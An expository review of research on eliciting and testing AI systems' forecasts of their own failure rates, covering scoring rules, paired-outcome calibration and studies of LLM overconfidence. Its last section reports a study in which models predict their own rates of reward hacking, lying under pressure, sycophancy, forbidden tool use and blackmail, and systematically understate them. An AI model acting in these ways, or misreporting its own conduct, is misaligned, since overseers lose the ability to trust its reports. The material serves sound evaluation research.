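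*Elicitation for Aggregation* (Frongillo, Chen and Kash, 2014) considers a scheme in which the tester sees the outcome, works out which rates are now plausible, draws one of them at random and scores the reported distribution as if that were the true rate. The paper shows that this scheme can reveal only the probability that the reporter gives to the outcome. Asking for a range doesn't help either. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) considers forecasters who believe only that the chance of rain is, for example, between 60% and 80%. It proves that no strictly proper rule exists for such forecasts, and that a proper rule would have to give every forecast the same score.

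Bengs and colleagues suggest that a meaningful score would need observed probabilities instead of outcomes, and that such data can't exist. They conclude that learning a distribution over probabilities requires a prior. But a tester who can repeat the run doesn't need to observe the failure rate directly.

### What a second run adds

If two runs share a failure rate p, both fail with probability p². Someone uncertain about p should therefore give this event a probability equal to the average of p² over their distribution (the second moment), which is the square of the mean plus the variance. This probability is about 1.98 in 10,000 for Model A and 1.01 in 10,000 for Model B. "Both runs fail" is a yes-or-no event, so the Brier score rewards an honest probability for it.

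Frongillo and colleagues built a scoring method from this idea. The tester asks for the probability p that the first run fails and the probability b that the two runs have the same outcome, then scores each answer with a proper scoring rule. For a Beta distribution, the two answers determine the size of the equivalent past sample, which is (1 − b)/(b − s), where s = p² + (1 − p)².

The answers have to be very precise when failures are rare. Both models have s = 0.9802. Model A's b is 0.980396, which gives a sample of 100 runs, and Model B's is 0.980202, which gives 10,000. If Model B rounded its b to 0.9802, the formula would divide by zero and imply an infinite sample.

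More runs reveal more of the distribution. The probability of r failures in n runs is the average of a degree-n polynomial in p, so it depends only on the first n moments (the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ). Conversely, the probabilities of all the possible counts determine those moments. Two distributions that share their first n moments give identical predictions for n runs, even if their tails differ.

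The runs must share a failure rate, and which rate that is depends on what the tester repeats. Repeating one prompt helps estimate the per-query failure probability for that prompt. Drawing a new task each time from one setting, such as a single law firm's requests, helps estimate the failure rate in that setting.

### Learning from pairs

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) trained models on pairs of outcomes to report this kind of uncertainty. A calibrated model might give a coin a 50% chance of heads because it has identified the coin as fair, or because it can't distinguish coins biased towards heads from coins biased towards tails. Johnson and colleagues call a model second-order calibrated if its stated mean and variance match those of the true probabilities among the inputs it treats alike. They proved that this is equivalent to ordinary calibration at predicting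 pairs of independent outcomes for the same input.

The "cheating" in the title refers to the model using the first outcome to predict the second. An expert who knows the true probabilities gains nothing from seeing the first outcome. For everyone else, the variance of the true probability equals the stated probability of an outcome times the increase in that probability after the outcome has occurred once. For Model A, this is 1% × (1.98% − 1%), or 0.000098, which is the variance of Beta(1, 99).

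Johnson and colleagues also turn a variance V into an interval. If the model is calibrated, the true probability differs from the stated one by more than √(V/β) for at most a fraction β of inputs. For Model A, this implies that at least 95% of rates are below 5.4%. The 95th percentile of the full Beta distribution is 3.0%, so the bound based only on the mean and variance is much looser.

Pairs of outcomes can also correct a model that isn't calibrated. If a model estimates p̂ when the true probability is p, its squared error on one outcome y, (y − p̂)², includes both the model's mistake and the randomness of the outcome. With two independent outcomes, the product (y₁ − p̂)(y₂ − p̂) averages to (p − p̂)², which reflects only the mistake. Johnson and colleagues compare this product with the model's reported variance on held-out pairs and widen its intervals as needed. The guarantee requires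 no assumption about how the true probabilities behave. Their illustration uses a million pairs and treats any variance below 0.02² as 0.02², so with a correction factor of 1, the narrowest 95% interval would still extend 9 percentage points on each side, too wide to be useful for a failure rate near 1%.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images with at least 50 human labels each. The models had to predict the share of people who would choose each label. In a harder version, Johnson and colleagues added extra classes and scrambled the centre of each image. The table compares each method's reported variance with its actual squared error, which are similar when a method is well calibrated.

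| Method | Reported variance | Actual squared error | Reported, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network, trained on single outcomes | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Best network trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled on the harder version, but its reported variance stayed the same. Its ordinary calibration error was 0.03 on both versions, so checking single-outcome calibration would not have revealed the problem.

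In a second experiment, Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model to make true statements about the digits of π. They compared the probability the model gave each statement before and after seeing it as an example answer. If the probability rises from 10% to 50%, the theory allows up to an 80% chance that the statement is false. The observed share of false statements was generally slightly below the theoretical limit. For some statements the probability fell instead, which can't happen in a calibrated model. In rare cases it fell by a factor of 10,000 or more, mostly when the statement was malformed.

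### From pairs to many outcomes

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to k outcomes per input. In its example, a model predicts a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast for each X-ray in a group. This could mean that every scan is ambiguous, or that half the patients clearly need a cast and half clearly don't. With one doctor's opinion per scan, the data look the same in both cases. With two opinions per scan, the doctors disagree half the time if the scans are ambiguous and never if they are clear.

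A model is higher-order calibrated if its whole stated distribution matches the distribution of true probabilities among the inputs it treats alike. A tester can't check this directly, but can collect k outcomes for each input and check whether the model correctly predicts how often each count occurs. Ahdritz and colleagues proved that a model that predicts these counts correctly also gives accurate estimates of the first k moments of the true distribution. For a yes-or-no outcome, they also proved that the average distance between the stated and true distributions is at most 1/(2√k) plus any error in predicting the counts. For k = 100, the first term is 5 percentage points.

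The remaining distance comes from chance variation in the counts. If every setting had a failure rate of exactly 1%, the observed failure rates in batches of 100 runs would have a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. Chance alone would make them as spread out as Model A's distribution. Dai and colleagues measured this effect in simulated tasks with exactly known probabilities. When k was small, predictors that closely matched the distribution of counts were much further from the distribution of true probabilities.

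Ahdritz and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10H by adjusting an ordinary image classifier with batches of human labels. The classifier's estimates of how much people disagreed about an image improved as k increased, with a significant gain beyond k = 2. But the amount of data needed could be a problem. For yes-or-no outcomes with k = 100, their guarantee of an average error of half a percentage point requires about 1.5 million batches for each group of inputs that the model treats alike. This is a worst-case figure, so an actual test might need far fewer.

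They describe the need for repeated outcomes as their main limitation, since some outcomes, such as a patient's health outcome, occur only once. This is less of a problem for AI systems, because a tester can start a fresh copy of the same model as often as the budget allows.

### Measuring the calibration error

*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) works out how quickly a tester can measure second-order calibration error from pairs. The paper defines this error as the average gap between the stated and true means plus the average gap between the stated and true second moments. If nearly every input gets a slightly different statement, there are no groups to average over, and the measurement may never become accurate. The paper solves this by adding a little random noise to the stated mean and variance. This makes the true moments vary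 smoothly with the statements, so a tester can fit a polynomial to them.

With n pairs, the measurement error is then at most proportional to (log n)^1.5/√n, and no method can do better than 1/√n in the worst case. If we ignore the logarithm, halving the error takes four times as many pairs. The result applies to the model with the added noise, which is meant to be deployed as well as tested. For a model with a fixed number of possible statements, simple averaging already achieves the 1/√n rate.

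In a simulation with 500 to 50,000 pairs, the error shrank slightly faster than this. Another simulation used an ensemble of 20 networks trained on only 24 examples. The ensemble's reported variances had a correlation of 0.10 with the true variances. Correcting the ensemble with 20,000 pairs raised the correlation to 0.74 and cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.04.

A test used 300 items about the weather, each with 20 real votes on its sentiment. The task was to find items on which two new voters would disagree. Checking 100 items found 46.4 disagreements when both moments were corrected, 30.9 when only the mean was corrected, and 49.8 when the true probabilities were known. However, Ciosek and colleagues constructed the model's statements so that neither number in a statement was informative without the other. The advantage could be smaller for an actual model.

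The 1/√n rate is slow for rare failures. The second moments of Models A and B differ by only 0.000097, and 1/√n falls to that size only at about 100 million pairs. This is a worst-case calculation, and comparing the two models directly takes fewer runs.

### A test based on counts of failures

These results suggest a test for an AI system that reports its own failure rate. The tester chooses many settings and a number of runs N for each. Before the runs, the system states the probability of each possible number of failures in every setting. The tester makes the runs, counts the failures and scores the stated probabilities with a strictly proper rule. For N = 100, the distributions of Models A and B imply these probabilities:

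| Failures in 100 runs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.7% | 36.8% |
| 1 | 25.1% | 36.8% |
| 2 | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| 3 or 4 | 9.5% | 7.7% |
| 5 or more | 3.0% | 0.4% |

*Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a review of methods for eliciting beliefs, notes that scoring rules often require a full distribution at once, which is difficult for human experts. Frongillo and colleagues offer a simpler method for counts. In their example, birdwatchers predict how many birds an observer will see in a minute by giving the expected count and the expected square of the count. A Brier-type rule rewards honest answers to both, whatever the shape of the distribution.

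The logarithmic score is convenient for calculating how many settings the test needs. It is the logarithm of the probability given to the count that occurred, so higher is better. Suppose failure rates vary between settings as Model A's distribution predicts. With 100 runs per setting, Model A then outscores Model B by an average of about 0.116 per setting. After 26 settings, this difference adds up to about 3, which corresponds to odds of 20 to 1. The next table gives the number of settings needed to reach those odds on average. For the rarer failures, it uses Beta(1, 99999) and Beta(100, 9999900), which both have a mean of 1 in 100,000.

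| Mean failure rate | Runs per setting | Settings needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | no number is enough | |
| 1% | 2 | about 80,000 | about 160,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 26 | 2,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | about 16 million | about 1.6 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 26 | 2.6 million |

When failures are rare, nearly all the evidence about the distribution's width comes from settings with at least two failures. With a mean rate of 1 in 100,000 and 100 runs per setting, the wide distribution predicts two or more failures in about one setting in a million, and the narrow one in about one in two million. Both give a 99.90% chance of no failures. A system would get almost the same score whichever distribution it reported, so it would have little incentive to report honestly. Running each setting enough times to expect about one failure would fix this, but for very rare failures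 that may take too many runs to be practical.

Adding runs in a single setting can't replace adding settings. Even unlimited runs in one setting reveal only one rate, which is a single draw from the distribution under test. If that rate were exactly 1%, the odds would favour Model B's distribution over Model A's by only about 11 to 1.

Detecting ordinary overconfidence takes more settings. Suppose a system states a 95% upper bound on its failure rate in each setting, but the true rate exceeds the bound in 15% of settings instead of 5%. Even if the tester makes enough runs to learn every true rate exactly, a test on 20 settings that wrongly rejects a well-calibrated system at most 5% of the time will detect the overconfidence only 35% of the time. With 100 settings, the detection rate rises to 94%.

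These figures assume that the system's errors in estimating its failure rates are independent across settings. If it underestimates its failure rate on all coding tasks for the same reason, 100 coding settings may provide little more evidence than one. A developer that forecasts misbehaviour rates before a release, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4, faces the same problem if one change in user behaviour shifts several rates at once.

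Testers might therefore check calibration separately for coding, legal work and other kinds of task, and report the worst result. But the worst of many noisy results will look bad even for a perfect forecaster. When Dai and colleagues scored the true probabilities this way, the estimated error was above zero at every sample size they tried. Testers can allow for this by simulating the scores an honest system would get by chance.

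## Language models estimating how many tasks they will get right

The test in the last section requires a system to state the probability of every possible number of failures, but researchers have mostly asked models simpler questions that give only a single estimate of the success rate. Some ask for the probability of success on each task and average the answers, and others ask how many tasks in a batch the model will get right. Psychologists found long ago that people's answers to these two questions can differ widely.

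### Confidence in an answer and confidence in a score

In *Probabilistic Mental Models* (1991), Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting gave 80 students in Konstanz 350 two-choice questions. The students stated a confidence between 50% and 100% after every answer, and after every 50 questions they estimated how many they had got right. Fifty questions came from an earlier general-knowledge test, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. The other 300 asked which of two West German cities had more inhabitants, using every pair from a random sample of 25 cities.

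| Correct answers out of 50 | General knowledge | Random city pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 26.5 | 35.9 |
| Implied by average confidence | 33.4 | 35.4 |
| Estimated by the students | about 25 | about 27 |

On general knowledge, the students' average confidence in single answers was 14 percentage points too high, but their estimates of how many questions they got right were only about one too low. On the city pairs, their average confidence almost exactly matched their accuracy, but their estimates of how many they got right were about nine too low. Gigerenzer and colleagues call this gap between the two kinds of judgement the confidence-frequency effect.

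They explain this by the reference classes people use to make each judgement. Someone comparing the sizes of two German cities thinks of German cities in general and looks for a clue, such as whether only one of the two has a team in the top football league. When only one did, it was the larger city in 91% of pairs, so 91% is a sensible confidence for a typical pair. But quiz writers like questions on which the usual clues mislead, such as whether New York or Rome is farther north (Rome is). Someone estimating how many questions they got right thinks of how they did on earlier quizzes. Each judgement is accurate if the questions are typical of the class the person has in mind.

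The students' estimated totals barely differed between the two sets, although they got nine more questions right in the city set. This fits the explanation, because both sets looked like quizzes. It also suggests that the first estimate was accurate only because that quiz was about as hard as the students expected. A model that estimated its failure rate from remembered benchmark scores would have the same weakness in deployment.

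In the main reply, Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky argued in 1992 that overconfidence had vanished on the random sample because its questions were easier. Several groups then found overconfidence with difficult samples, including Brenner, Koehler and colleagues in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* (1996). Gigerenzer and colleagues had shown that city questions chosen to be as hard as the general-knowledge ones produced the same overconfidence. This rules out subject matter as the cause, but it can't show whether selection or difficulty is responsible, because choosing hard questions changes both.

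The critics acknowledged the gap between the two judgements. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, quotes Kahneman and Tversky crediting an earlier researcher, May, with first reporting that average confidence is generally too high while estimates of the total number correct are generally low.

If confidences are probabilities, the expected number of correct answers is their sum, so a student can't consistently expect both 33 and 25 correct answers from the same 50. Gigerenzer and colleagues reply that for a strict frequentist a single answer has no probability, so there is no inconsistency. The students did not seem to treat confidences as frequencies. They estimated that 93% of the answers they had marked as 100% certain were right, and the true figure was 89%. In a second experiment, the researchers told 97 new students that X% of the answers given X% confidence should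 be correct, and the effect remained. A developer who wants a failure rate from a model should therefore ask for both its confidence in each answer and its estimate of the total number correct, then check whether the two agree.

### Four chatbots before and after a test

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked people and ChatGPT, Gemini (formerly Bard), Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku how confident they were in each answer and how many answers they would get right. In the first two of five studies, the answers were predictions, and participants estimated their total after making them. The first study covered ten weeks of American football games, with 502 people and one run per chatbot per week. The second covered nine Oscar categories, with 106 people and 15 runs per chatbot. ChatGPT estimated that it would get 67.1% of the football games right and got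 66.4%, while Bard estimated 65.7% and got 56.7%. For the Oscars, Gemini estimated on average that it would get 6.13 categories right, and its average score was also 6.13.

In the other three studies, participants estimated their total number of correct answers before the main round as well as after it. In the first of these, they named the subjects of 20 quick sketches. The second used 22 trivia questions that were hard to look up, and the third used 30 questions about an unnamed university. Each chatbot did the sketches 30 times and each set of questions 100 times.

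| Task | Participant | Correct | Forecast before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | 164 people | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| 22 trivia questions | 110 people | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| | Claude Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
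| 30 university questions | 110 people | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| | ChatGPT | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| | Claude Sonnet | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| | Claude Haiku | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

People lowered their estimates after every task. After the trivia, they thought they had done worse than if they had flipped a coin. ChatGPT and Gemini raised their estimates every time, even though their forecasts were already too high. Gemini recognised fewer than one sketch in 20 but afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14 in 20. Haiku was the only chatbot to lower its estimate. It did so twice, and both times the new estimate was closer to its score.

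Cash and colleagues conclude that the chatbots largely fail to learn from experience. However, nobody marked the answers in the main round, so the chatbots could learn only from having produced them. People may notice that they are struggling, while a chatbot may have no comparable signal.

Each of these totals is a direct estimate of a success rate on a known set of tasks. Cash and colleagues also collected a confidence rating for every item, which they used to test whether participants were more confident when they were right. The article does not compare the average of these ratings with the totals, so it does not show whether chatbots have the confidence-frequency effect.

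### Coding and agent tasks

Studies of programming have mostly asked models for their probability of success on each task, then averaged the answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting it. Every model's average estimate was higher than its actual success rate. Overconfidence fell steadily from the weakest Claude model to the strongest, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

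They also gave ten models 500 longer software-repair tasks and asked for a new probability of success after each tool call (each time the model ran a command or opened a file). Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average as it worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. They had expected the estimates to improve as the models got to know a task.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder repair tasks. One agent attempted the tasks, and another agent running the same model estimated the chance of success at several stages.

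| Average over 100 tasks | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Estimate three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Estimate on reviewing the finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Gemini's 77% figure comes from assessing finished work, while its forecasts before starting averaged 99%. Confidence fell partway through about as much on attempts that succeeded as on attempts that failed, so the drop is weak evidence that the estimates were becoming more realistic.

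Asking the reviewer to hunt for bugs lowered its estimates. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they fell by 11 or 12 points on working and broken patches alike, so the prompt did not help the model tell them apart. A standard statistical correction fitted to known outcomes reduced the calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual success among predictions of similar confidence) to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting prompt.

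A model's estimate of its success rate can be used to work out its failure rate even if the model can't tell good patches from bad ones. If the estimate is always 38 points too high, subtracting 38 corrects it. Measuring that gap requires scored tasks, which already give the failure rate for those tasks directly, so the model's estimate is useful only if the gap stays about the same on unscored tasks.

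Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) ran a small test of this in *Blind Spots*. Three models stated their probability of success on each task in two sets of command-line tasks, TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each model then attempted every task 32 times.

| | Success on TBLite | Overstated by | Success on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
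| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

If a developer had scored a model only on TBLite and assumed the same success rate on the harder set, the estimate would be off by 10 to 24 points, depending on the model. Taking the model's average confidence on the harder set and subtracting the gap between its average confidence and its success rate on TBLite would give an estimate off by only 2 or 3 points. This is the best evidence here that a model's estimates of its own success rate can give a developer information that an earlier test does not, although it comes from three models and two rather similar sets of tasks.

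The repeated attempts also make it possible to check a model's estimate for a single task, because they estimate the per-query failure probability. Qwen3.5-9B estimated an 88% chance of success on one task and then failed all 32 attempts, which puts the 95% upper bound on its chance of success at about 9%. A single failure would have been only weak evidence against the 88% estimate. GLM-5.2 also estimated 88% for that task and succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, or 81%.

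### Overconfidence on hard tasks, underconfidence on easy ones

A fixed correction doesn't work if the size of the error depends on how hard the tasks are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found such a dependence in a study of 11 models that was preregistered, meaning the planned analyses were published in advance. Across six question sets, the models were 88% confident on average and 79% correct. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test and on spotting false answers, but mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did best. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues describe their comparison across the existing question sets as post hoc.

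The sixth set, LifeEval, varies difficulty while keeping the question the same. The prompt gives a person's sex and current age, and the model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability for that guess, so a tester can score each stated probability without waiting for repeated outcomes. With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With wider margins, the models tended to be underconfident.

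On LifeEval, which asks about the lifespans of strangers, a model that gave the same confidence whatever the margin would become about one point more overconfident for every point of difficulty. Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence rose by 0.996 points. The average rise was 0.73 for the six chat models and 0.17 for the five models trained to reason before answering. Reasoning gave no such advantage in the agent tasks of Barkan and colleagues. One likely reason is that a model can estimate a stranger's lifespan from what it knows about mortality, but needs knowledge of itself to forecast its own success.

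The hard-easy effect can occur without any general optimism or pessimism. If confidence is a noisy guide to difficulty, it will vary less than the true success rate, so it will be too high on hard tasks and too low on easy ones. *Blind Spots* shows a mild version of this effect, with each gap 2 or 3 points wider on the harder set.

For a system that rarely fails, almost every task is easy, so the effect suggests that the model would overstate its failure rate. Rounding could also lead to overstatement, and four of the 11 models gave only rounded confidences on LifeEval. A model that fails once in 10,000 runs but never states more than 99% confidence predicts at least 100 failures in those runs. If it rounds up to 100%, it predicts none.

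### Whether experience or training corrects the estimates

In Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Oppenheimer suggests that a chatbot might do better after thousands or millions of trials. Barkan and colleagues tried far fewer, offering each model a sequence of nine contracts. Each contract was for one Python task and paid $1 for success but cost $1 for failure. The model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it attempted the task and learned the result, which it could still see when considering later contracts. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them, and repeated the experiment with 512 sequences.

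GPT-4.1's forecasts hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5's forecasts fell somewhat, but by the fifth contract it was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profit rose. Its ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones did not improve, so the increase came from declining more of the tasks it already rated less likely to succeed. No model's average forecast fell to 50%, even with a record of failing half the time. A developer who saw only the decisions might conclude that Sonnet had learned its success rate, but much of the change came from greater caution while its estimates remained too high.

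*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that asking for a model's confidence and its answer in separate prompts significantly reduced overconfidence on two sets of exam questions.

Researchers have also trained models to assess themselves. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) distinguished the probability a model assigns to its answer being true, P(True), from the probability it assigns to knowing the answer, P(IK), and trained a predictor of P(IK). In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose between solving a question and delegating it to a stronger model. They set the training target by having the original model attempt each question five times, and counted a maths question as solvable if at least one attempt succeeded.

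One version of Qwen3-4B, which the researchers had fine-tuned on explanations written by a stronger model, chose to solve 82.4% of the maths questions, very close to the 81.8% that were solvable. The totals matched closely because the model wrongly kept about 11% of questions and wrongly delegated 10%, so the two kinds of error nearly cancelled. They might not cancel on a different mix of questions. Only 79.0% of the individual choices were right, compared with 81.8% if the model had chosen "solve" every time. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct choices instead of giving examples to copy, raised the share of correct choices to 87.8%.

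Training a model to report on its ability can also change that ability. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models on the bare labels, the models kept on average 34% of their original performance in maths and 20% in science, so the labels no longer described them accurately. Reinforcement learning left performance essentially unchanged.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small Qwen model that carries out household tasks in a text game. At each step, the model output a probability that it would complete the task, and the training rewarded a good Brier score. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, without making the model worse at the tasks. Most of the improvement came from identifying which tasks it would fail. Distinguishing failing from successful attempts at the same task was much harder for the model, but forecasting the failure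 rate over a mix of tasks doesn't require that skill.

In a separate test on recorded shopping tasks, Hathidara compared several scoring rules. A model trained with the Brier score gave a random step from a successful attempt higher confidence than one from a failed attempt 86% of the time. With the absolute difference, which is not a proper score, the figure was 84%. These percentages depend only on the order of the confidences, so they would be the same if training had pushed all the confidences towards 0% and 100%. Averaging the confidences could therefore still give a badly wrong failure rate.

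### No range around the estimate

None of these studies asked a model for an interval or distribution for its own success rate. Cash and colleagues asked for a total as a single number, and the studies of coding, agents and LifeEval collected probabilities for single cases or yes-or-no choices. Moore and Healy distinguish overestimating one's performance from overprecision, which is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. Psychologists usually measure overprecision by asking for 90% intervals, which turn out too narrow. The experiments above would not detect overprecision in a model that forecast its score correctly on average.

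As with Models A and B, existing answers can't show how unsure a model is of its overall success rate, because they give only a separate probability for each task. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews gave an average success probability of 73% over 100 tasks, but only 35 attempts succeeded. If the outcomes were independent with the stated probabilities, the number of successes would have a standard deviation of at most 4.4, and 35 would be more than eight standard deviations below the expected 73.

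Asking a model for the same forecast many times doesn't help either. ChatGPT's 100 forecasts of its score on the trivia questions had a mean of 17.1 and a standard deviation of 0.9, but its average score was 13.8, nearly four standard deviations lower. The variation between forecasts measures only how consistent they are, so it can be small even when the forecasts are wrong.

A direct test would be to ask a model for a 90% range before each of many batches of tasks and count how often the score fell within the range. Even if the model's success rate were known to be exactly 35%, the range for a batch of 100 would have to be about 27 to 43 to allow for chance. The models in the studies by Kaddour and Suvarna and their colleagues failed on between 27% and 78% of tasks. Rare failures would require much larger batches, as in the test based on counts, because at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000,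 a model could give a range of 99 to 100 successes for every batch of 100 and almost always be right.

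## Language models estimating how often they would misbehave

Measuring how often a model would lie under pressure or misuse a tool is harder than scoring it on a thousand coding tasks, because realistic tests are expensive to build and cover few of the situations the model will meet. Asking the model for the rate would be much easier. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how accurate models' answers are.

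### Comparing stated and measured rates

The study uses nine tests. Seven cover demographic bias, misuse of forbidden tools, exam accuracy, sycophancy, reward hacking (picking an answer that the model believes is wrong because it earns more points), lying under pressure, and blackmail and similar acts by an agent whose goals are under threat. The other two measure how often an airline's customer-service agent breaks the airline's policy and how often it passes customers to a human. Blandfort and Pawar tried 15 prediction methods on six small or mid-sized models and on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran the last three both with and without reasoning, which makes twelve entries in total.

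Each test consists of several conditions. In the sycophancy test, each condition is one subject from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The model answers 20 questions on the subject, and a user then insists that a different option is correct. The measured rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons. The researchers get the predicted rate by asking the model how many times in 100 such situations it would change its answer. They then calculate the correlation between predicted and measured rates across subjects.

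Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject, which scores zero because identical predictions can't rank the subjects. When Llama saw the exact questions, its predictions had a correlation of 0.20 with its measured rates. The other models' average measured rates, which can be calculated without asking Llama anything, had a correlation of 0.37 with Llama's measured rates.

Correlation shows only whether the predictions rise and fall with the measured rates. A model that predicts 1%, 2% and 3% when the true rates are 10%, 20% and 30% has a perfect correlation but understates every rate tenfold. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also report the average size of the errors and the average over- or understatement.

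The measured rates are noisy. With 20 questions, a measured rate near 30% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so even a perfect predictor would have a correlation below 1. The researchers estimate the highest correlation that could be expected from such a predictor, which they call the noise ceiling. They drop any combination of model and test in which noise outweighs real differences or the model behaves the same way in every condition, leaving 93 of the 108 combinations.

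The most important control is to ask models the same question about "capable AI agents in general". If models know something about themselves in particular, their answers about themselves should predict their behaviour better than their answers about agents in general.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with measured rates | Average error (points) | Average bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
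| Model about itself, from a description | 0.04 | 25 | −19 |
| Model about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 | 27 | −7 |
| Model about itself, seeing the exact items | 0.24 | 23 | −9 |
| Model about AI agents in general, seeing the exact items | 0.28 | 24 | −2 |
| Other models about themselves, seeing the exact items | 0.35 | 22 | −8 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 | 18 | −1 |

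Seeing the items improved the models' predictions, but asking about "you" did not improve them further. The correlation of 0.35 for other models' answers is partly due to averaging several predictions, which removes some of the noise. In a fairer comparison that took each model's answers singly, they had a correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with the behaviour of other models. Larger models' predictions were not detectably better.

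Seeing their past records didn't give models an advantage in predicting their own behaviour either. When models saw their own measured rates of misbehaviour in other conditions, their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with their behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records had a correlation of 0.28.

On some tests, a model's self-knowledge can add little to predictions of its results. Models tend to score lower on the same exam subjects, so only about 4% of the reliable variation in accuracy is specific to one model. For violations of the airline's policy, about 97% is specific to one model, and the average of other models is useless for predicting its results. Self-reports were no better, with a correlation of 0.01, or 0.11 when the model saw the items. This is weak evidence, because the test has only seven scored conditions and the model saw only the start of each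 conversation.

### The effect of asking about "you"

On the six tests where a high rate is bad, models estimated lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 15 points when they had only a description of the test and 9 points when they saw the test items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they estimated slightly higher rates for themselves.

When asked about "you", models tend to answer that they would not misbehave, which seems to be a statement of policy rather than an estimate. The same models estimate a frequency when asked about a typical assistant. In a follow-up with six models, 72% of answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% for otherwise identical questions about AI agents in general.

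Blandfort and Pawar recommend the question that asks about AI agents in general and includes the exact items, calling it the best calibrated. It has the smallest average bias, but its average error is a point larger than that of the question about "you". Asking about AI agents in general instead of "you" mostly raises the estimates, which helps only when they are too low. For example, when given a description instead of the exact items, models understated their own reward hacking by 2 points but overstated that of AI agents in general by 31.

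The average understatement of 19 points is also partly due to which combinations the researchers dropped. In nine of the dropped combinations, the model never misbehaved in any condition, so an answer of 0% would have been about right. If the models did answer 0% in those cases, including them would reduce the average understatement to about 17 points.

### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on measurements of each model's own behaviour, to teach it how strongly it tends to say "yes". They measured this tendency as how much more often the model affirms a behaviour when the affirming answer is "yes" than when it is "no". The training improved the models' predictions on held-out categories of question. For Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation between predicted and measured tendency rose from 0.46 to 0.93.

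But training also changed the models' tendency to misbehave, much as it changed ability in Yang and colleagues' study. Llama's tendency shifted by about 27 percentage points and Gemma's by about 5, so a developer has to measure the behaviour again after training. As with task success, self-reports are then useful only for behaviours that nobody has measured, and Blandfort and Pawar found no broad transfer to other behaviours. The correlation for Gemma's self-reports on demographic bias did rise by 0.41. However, the average of other models also became a better predictor of Gemma's behaviour, by 0.12, because training had made Gemma more typical.

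Training Llama to predict its next response raised its accuracy on questions such as what its second word would be from 46% to 74%, but the average correlation for its self-reported rates only rose from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that a model computes its next response when it reads a prompt, so training can teach it to report the result, but that no single computation contains its rate over many situations. They say researchers could test this by looking inside the model.

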